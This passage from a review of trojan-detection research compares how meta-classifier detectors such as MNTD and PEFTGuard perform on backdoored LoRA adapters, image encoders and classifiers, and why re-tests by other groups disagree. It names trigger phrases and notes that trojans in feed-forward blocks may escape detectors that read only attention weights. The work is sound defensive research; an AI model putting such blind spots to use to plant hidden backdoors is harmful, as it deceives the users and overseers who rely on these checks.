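| Sentence structure | 61%, 0.845 | 57%, 0.828 | 99%, 0.998 | 95%, 0.986 |
| Biblical style | 50%, 0.718 | 50%, 0.795 | 50%, 0.849 | 100%, 1.000 |

The average AUC on unseen attacks is 0.82, but accuracy is mostly near 50%, as if the detector gave almost every adapter the same label. Because the clean adapters come from the same task in every test, the detector is probably missing nearly all the trojaned ones. Their scores are higher than the clean adapters' but still below the cut-off. A defender could lower the cut-off, but with an AUC of 0.7 this would cause many false alarms.

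Detectors trained on the rare-word attack were the worst at recognising the other attacks, and those trained on the sentence-structure attack were the best. The rare words may leave a trace specific to those words, whereas changes of structure and style both affect a whole text. The scores alone can't confirm this explanation.

The team then trained on three attacks at a time and tested on the fourth. AUC on the unseen attack rose to 0.92–0.99, and accuracy to 90–95%. For the biblical style, this was hardly better than training on sentence structure alone (AUC 0.989 against 0.986), but for the other three attacks it clearly beat the best single-attack population.

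Variety accounts for only part of the gain. The team also changed the training objective to pull adapters of the same class together, and averaged the parameters of three trained classifiers.

### Other kinds of adapter

After training on adapters of rank 256, the *PEFTGuard* detector was at least 96% accurate on adapters with ranks from 8 to 2,048, with AUCs of 0.995 or more. A detector trained on LoRA adapters was also at least 99% accurate on three of the four other adapter methods.

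On the fourth method, AdaLoRA, the AUC was 0.000 because every clean adapter scored higher than every trojaned one in all three training runs. A detector trained on AdaLoRA adapters classified new ones with 100% accuracy. Pitzalis and colleagues found a milder reversal (AUC 0.26) with entirely different features, so the cause is probably the AdaLoRA adapters rather than one detector.

Where an adapter changes the model also matters. Lelle trained adapters that changed both the attention layers and the feed-forward blocks, which process each word's representation separately. He ran a trojaned adapter on 30 prompts containing the trigger, and the trojan worked on 73% of them. Replacing the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 with those of a clean adapter reduced this to 3%, while replacing the outputs of the attention layers' value matrices never brought it below 47%.

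This result comes from a single pair of adapters, but it suggests a possible weakness in detectors that examine only attention matrices, such as *PEFTGuard*. Most adapters in their populations change only those matrices, so any trojan those adapters contain must be there. An outside adapter may have most of its trojan in the feed-forward blocks, which these detectors don't examine.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used an even narrower population. Their adapters each changed a single layer of the base model, and all had the same rank. For each of three base models, they trained the detector on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters and tested it on 50 of each. The trojaned adapters used the same two triggers in training and test, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The perfect scores therefore show that the detector recognises new adapters with triggers it saw in training.

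### Random variation within one base model

Fine-tuning from a shared base model still leaves some randomness. A LoRA adapter usually starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B, so its change to the base weights starts at zero, but the direction of that change later depends on A. Lelle measured how much this random start affects the statistic that separated adapters perfectly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model but failed on a 7-billion-parameter one.

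| Base model | Average shift from the trojan | Standard deviation among clean adapters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 2.1 | 0.26 |

The units are millionths. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, these ratios would give AUCs of 0.999 and 0.57, close to the 1.000 and 0.65 that Lelle observed. He attributes the noise on the 7B model to the adapters' random starting values, but the random seed also set the order of the training data, so either could be the cause.

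The larger model was also easier to attack. The trojan worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts with 15 poisoned examples on the 7B model and 23 on the smaller one.

*PEFTGuard* nevertheless detected trojans in adapters for models of 7 to 13 billion parameters almost perfectly. The two results are compatible because Lelle reduced each adapter to a single number and had only a few 7B adapters, some of them barely poisoned. *PEFTGuard* used a billion numbers per adapter and hundreds of training adapters, and the trojaned adapters were trained on data that was 5% poisoned. A trojan may be too faint to affect the overall size of the weight changes but still alter particular weights consistently, and a detector can learn that pattern only from a population trained on the same base model.

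Transferring detectors to another base model remains the main obstacle. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared 2,104 adapters for three model families using five statistics per adapter. Adapters for the same family were much more alike than adapters for different families, whether or not they contained a trojan. The most informative statistic also differed between families, so the researchers fitted a separate detector for each family.

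*PEFTGuard* needs a new classifier whenever the dimensions of the weight matrices change. It also reports that one classifier worked well on several base models after their matrices were shrunk to a common size, but it does not establish whether this works on a base model that is not in the population.

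## Re-tests by other research groups

Xu and colleagues reported AUCs above 0.9 in most of their tests of MNTD. Other groups usually run MNTD as a baseline for their own methods, and several found that it did little better than guessing. Some of this gap arises because these groups report accuracy at a fixed cut-off rather than AUC.

### Trojaned image encoders

A trojaned image encoder gives any picture with the trigger nearly the same features as an object the attacker chose, so the classifiers that users build on those features inherit the trojan.

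*TrojanDec*, by Liu, Wang and Jia, presents a method that checks each input image for a trigger. To show that earlier defences fail on trojaned encoders, they joined encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 to classifiers for three other datasets and ran MNTD on each combination as if it were an ordinary classifier. MNTD's accuracy was 53.12% for STL-10 (photographs of objects), 50.51% for SVHN (street numbers) and 55.67% for EuroSAT (landscapes).

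Liu and colleagues label these figures "detection accuracy on trojaned encoders". If half the tested models were clean, MNTD performed close to chance. If all of them were trojaned, the figures are the share that MNTD caught, which is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues do not describe the shadow models, the number of models they tested or the cut-off.

*BadEncoder* (2021), which introduced the attack that *TrojanDec* uses by default, describes a similar test in more detail. Jia, Liu and Gong built 10 classifiers for STL-10 on a clean encoder and 10 on a trojaned one. Their population had 200 clean and 200 trojaned shadow models, trained on STL-10 with jumbo sampling and patches of 2×2 to 10×10 pixels. They trained 50 meta-classifiers, whose accuracy on the 20 classifiers averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.00.

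Every meta-classifier therefore got exactly 10 of the 20 right, most likely by giving them all the same label. A detector with a badly placed cut-off does this even if it scores every trojaned model above every clean one. The shadow models also had a different kind of trojan, learned from mislabelled STL-10 images, whereas the attack changes only the encoder and not the classifier's training. Jia and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is why MNTD failed.

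They also ran a version of MNTD on the encoders themselves, training it on the same attack it had to detect. They pre-trained 200 clean shadow encoders on 2% of CIFAR-10 and used their own attack to make a trojaned copy of each. The average accuracy rose only to 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17.

This result is weak evidence because the test had only three clean and three trojaned encoders. A detector with 70% accuracy would get three or fewer of the six right about a quarter of the time. Using 50 meta-classifiers hardly helps, since they all judged the same six encoders. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more shadow models might have improved accuracy.

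### Eight attacks on five datasets

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, by Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, compares a new detector called TRODO with nine earlier ones. Of the nine, only MNTD learns from a population of models. For each dataset and attack goal, the test set has 160 clean ResNet18 classifiers and 20 trojaned ones for each of eight attacks. The attacks are patches, blended patterns, SIG, WaNet, BppAttack, input-aware triggers, colour changes and SSBA, which hides a different faint trigger in each picture. A second version of the test uses adversarially trained networks.

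The table shows MNTD's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | One target label | One target label, adversarial training | All-to-all | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 57.4 | 51.3 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.9 | 52.3 | 23.0 | 18.6 |
| GTSRB | 65.2 | 55.9 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.4 | 48.8 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| PubFig (faces) | 56.7 | 50.0 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Mean | 58.1 | 51.7 | 23.8 | 21.1 |

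(The published mean for the second column is 54.7, but its five figures average 51.7.) TRODO's means were between 86% and 91%.

The all-to-all figures are hard to believe. On a balanced test set, a detector gets 50% by guessing or by giving every model the same label. To get 23.8%, MNTD would have to flag clean models 52 percentage points more often than trojaned ones. Xu and colleagues had found these attacks easy for MNTD to detect.

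The result for another baseline, ABS, suggests a problem with the figures. ABS looks for individual neurons that control a network's output. Its all-to-all mean is 30.4%, although Mirzaei and colleagues say they held its false-positive rate at 5%. A detector that correctly classifies 95% of clean models has an accuracy of at least 47.5% on a balanced set, even if it misses every trojan. Either the column does not show accuracy on a balanced set, or the cut-offs were not set as described.

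Mirzaei and colleagues ran the baselines from their public code but do not describe the population of models used to train MNTD. If they kept MNTD's usual patches and blended patterns, that population lacked most of the eight attacks. They report per-attack results only for TRODO, so readers cannot check whether MNTD did better on the two attacks it would have seen in training. They did not include MNTD in their tests on two other architectures or on TrojAI's models.

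### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 competition whose networks Huster and colleagues used. The organisers trained 3,000 networks for its detection track, half of them trojaned, and split them equally between training, validation and test sets. The networks covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, so teams had about 125 clean and 125 trojaned training models per dataset. The triggers were patches and blended patterns, but the organisers had modified the attacks to make the trojans harder to detect.

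The final round used 1,000 MNIST networks with trojans from another track of the competition, because attackers can also train trojans to evade a known detector. These are the AUCs on the test networks:

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

MNTD's low score in the detection track can't be due to unfamiliar attacks, because the training and test networks contained the same two kinds of trojan. The organisers' modification to make trojans harder to detect probably explains part of it. In a separate track, the organisers scored each set of trojaned MNIST networks by the highest AUC that any of three detectors, including MNTD, achieved on it. The highest AUC was 0.94 for ordinary trojans and 0.74 for the organisers' harder ones.

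MNTD's queries and meta-classifier missed differences in the training networks that would have allowed much better detection. The best teams detected almost every trojan, even though the rules barred them from training more trojaned networks. The linear classifier of Huster and colleagues also did far better than MNTD on this collection.

The organisers seem to have run MNTD more or less as supplied. In the competition forum thread *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*, ildefons (2022) asked why their own run of the baseline code scored below the leaderboard's, and was told that both used the same code. The leaderboard version had trained on all the released networks instead of 80% of them. In another thread, a co-organiser told amsqr (2022) that Neural Cleanse and ABS typically scored within 10 points of MNTD in early experiments. The organisers had written their own version of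 Neural Cleanse and adapted ABS, and had not yet checked either with its original authors.

### The original code with a different cut-off

In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues test MNTD with its released code and the full 4,096 shadow models. They confirm that its AUC is good under the original settings. But the code sets the cut-off at the median score of a set of test models, and a user with a single downloaded model has no such set.

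Qiu and colleagues instead used the median score of the shadow models as the cut-off. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 52.5% for all ten meta-classifiers (five for MNIST and five for CIFAR-10), on both patches and blended patterns. For the first MNIST meta-classifier, the median score was −4.69 among the shadow models and 15.70 among the patch test models. Nearly all the test models scored above the cut-off, so the detector flagged clean models as well as trojaned ones.

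The scores shifted because the test models were trained differently from the shadow models. When Qiu and colleagues trained the clean CIFAR-10 test models for eight epochs instead of four and left the trojaned ones at four, the AUC on patches fell almost to 0.5. Clean models scored higher the longer they were trained. The meta-classifier may have learned to treat the extra updates in its trojaned shadow models as a sign of a trojan.

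They also tested VGG11, a standard architecture, training the networks on the whole dataset. With 50 passes for both clean and trojaned networks, the AUC was 0.43. With 100 passes for the clean networks and 50 for the trojaned ones, it was 0.13, meaning MNTD usually rated the clean networks as more likely to be trojaned. The shadow models were still the original small networks, so the 0.43 reflects a new architecture as well as longer training, while the drop to 0.13 comes only from training the clean networks longer.

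### Explaining the gap

The next table sets each re-test beside the closest result from Xu and colleagues. Population sizes are clean plus trojaned models.

| Re-test | Population | Trojans tested | Score | Closest original AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TrojanDec* | Not described | In the encoder | 51–56% accuracy | 0.93 (latent attack) |
| *BadEncoder*, classifiers | 200 + 200 | In the encoder | 50% accuracy | 0.93 (latent attack) |
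| *BadEncoder*, encoders | 200 + 200, same attack | In the encoder | 52% accuracy | None |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Not described | Eight attacks, one target label | 58% accuracy | 0.92–1.00 (patch, blended) |
| Mirzaei and colleagues | Not described | Eight attacks, all-to-all | 24% accuracy | 0.99–1.00 |
| Mazeika and colleagues | About 125 + 125 per dataset | Harder patch and blended | AUC 0.63 | 0.92–1.00 |
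| Qiu and colleagues | 2,048 + 2,048 | Ordinary patch and blended | 50–53% accuracy | 0.92–1.00 |
| Qiu and colleagues, VGG11 | 2,048 + 2,048 | Poisoned VGG11 networks | AUC 0.43 | 0.81–0.90 (unseen architectures) |

A misplaced cut-off could explain every accuracy in the table except the 24%. If clean and trojaned scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 can be 84% accurate at the best cut-off and 50% accurate at a bad one. *TrojanDec*, *BadEncoder* and Mirzaei and colleagues report neither AUCs nor the underlying scores, so their results don't show whether a detector failed to separate clean from trojaned models or separated them but used the wrong cut-off.

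That explanation doesn't apply to the challenge's AUC of 0.63, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy at best under the same assumption. Yang and colleagues' comparison with ArcGen also used AUC and a population with the right trojans, but MNTD's score on CIFAR-10 patches dropped from the original 0.92 to 0.69, even on familiar architectures.

Yang and colleagues planted ordinary patch trojans, so hard-to-detect attacks can't explain that drop. But their networks were much better trained than the original ones, and their population was smaller and mixed three architectures. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and the published results do not separate their effects.

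The evidence on population mismatch is mixed. The mismatch was certainly present in the first *BadEncoder* test and may have been present in *TrojanDec*, where the population is unknown. But adding the right attack to the population barely helped in the second *BadEncoder* test. Qiu and colleagues found that training length had an effect, which suggests that a defender has to match how the target models were trained as well as what trojans they contain.

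Population size is another possible cause. The challenge provided about 250 networks per dataset, close to the 256 that Xu and colleagues found sufficient for ordinary patches on small networks. Detecting harder trojans in larger networks may require more. Running MNTD on the challenge's tasks with several thousand networks would test this, but none of the re-tests varied population size.

Some researchers also had a reason to prefer a weak baseline. Jia and colleagues were presenting an attack, and Mirzaei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues were presenting rival detectors. Liu and colleagues had less reason to, since *TrojanDec* inspects pictures rather than models. Nobody can measure this influence from the papers, but it is an unlikely explanation for MNTD's poor results in the challenge, because three of MNTD's inventors (Xiaojun Xu, Huichen Li and Bo Li) co-wrote the challenge's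 report.

The re-tests may also contain set-up mistakes. Qiu and colleagues guarded against this by first reproducing MNTD's good AUC under its original settings. *TrojanDec*, *BadEncoder* and Mirzaei and colleagues report no such check, so it is unclear whether their copies of MNTD would have detected even the trojans in the original test.
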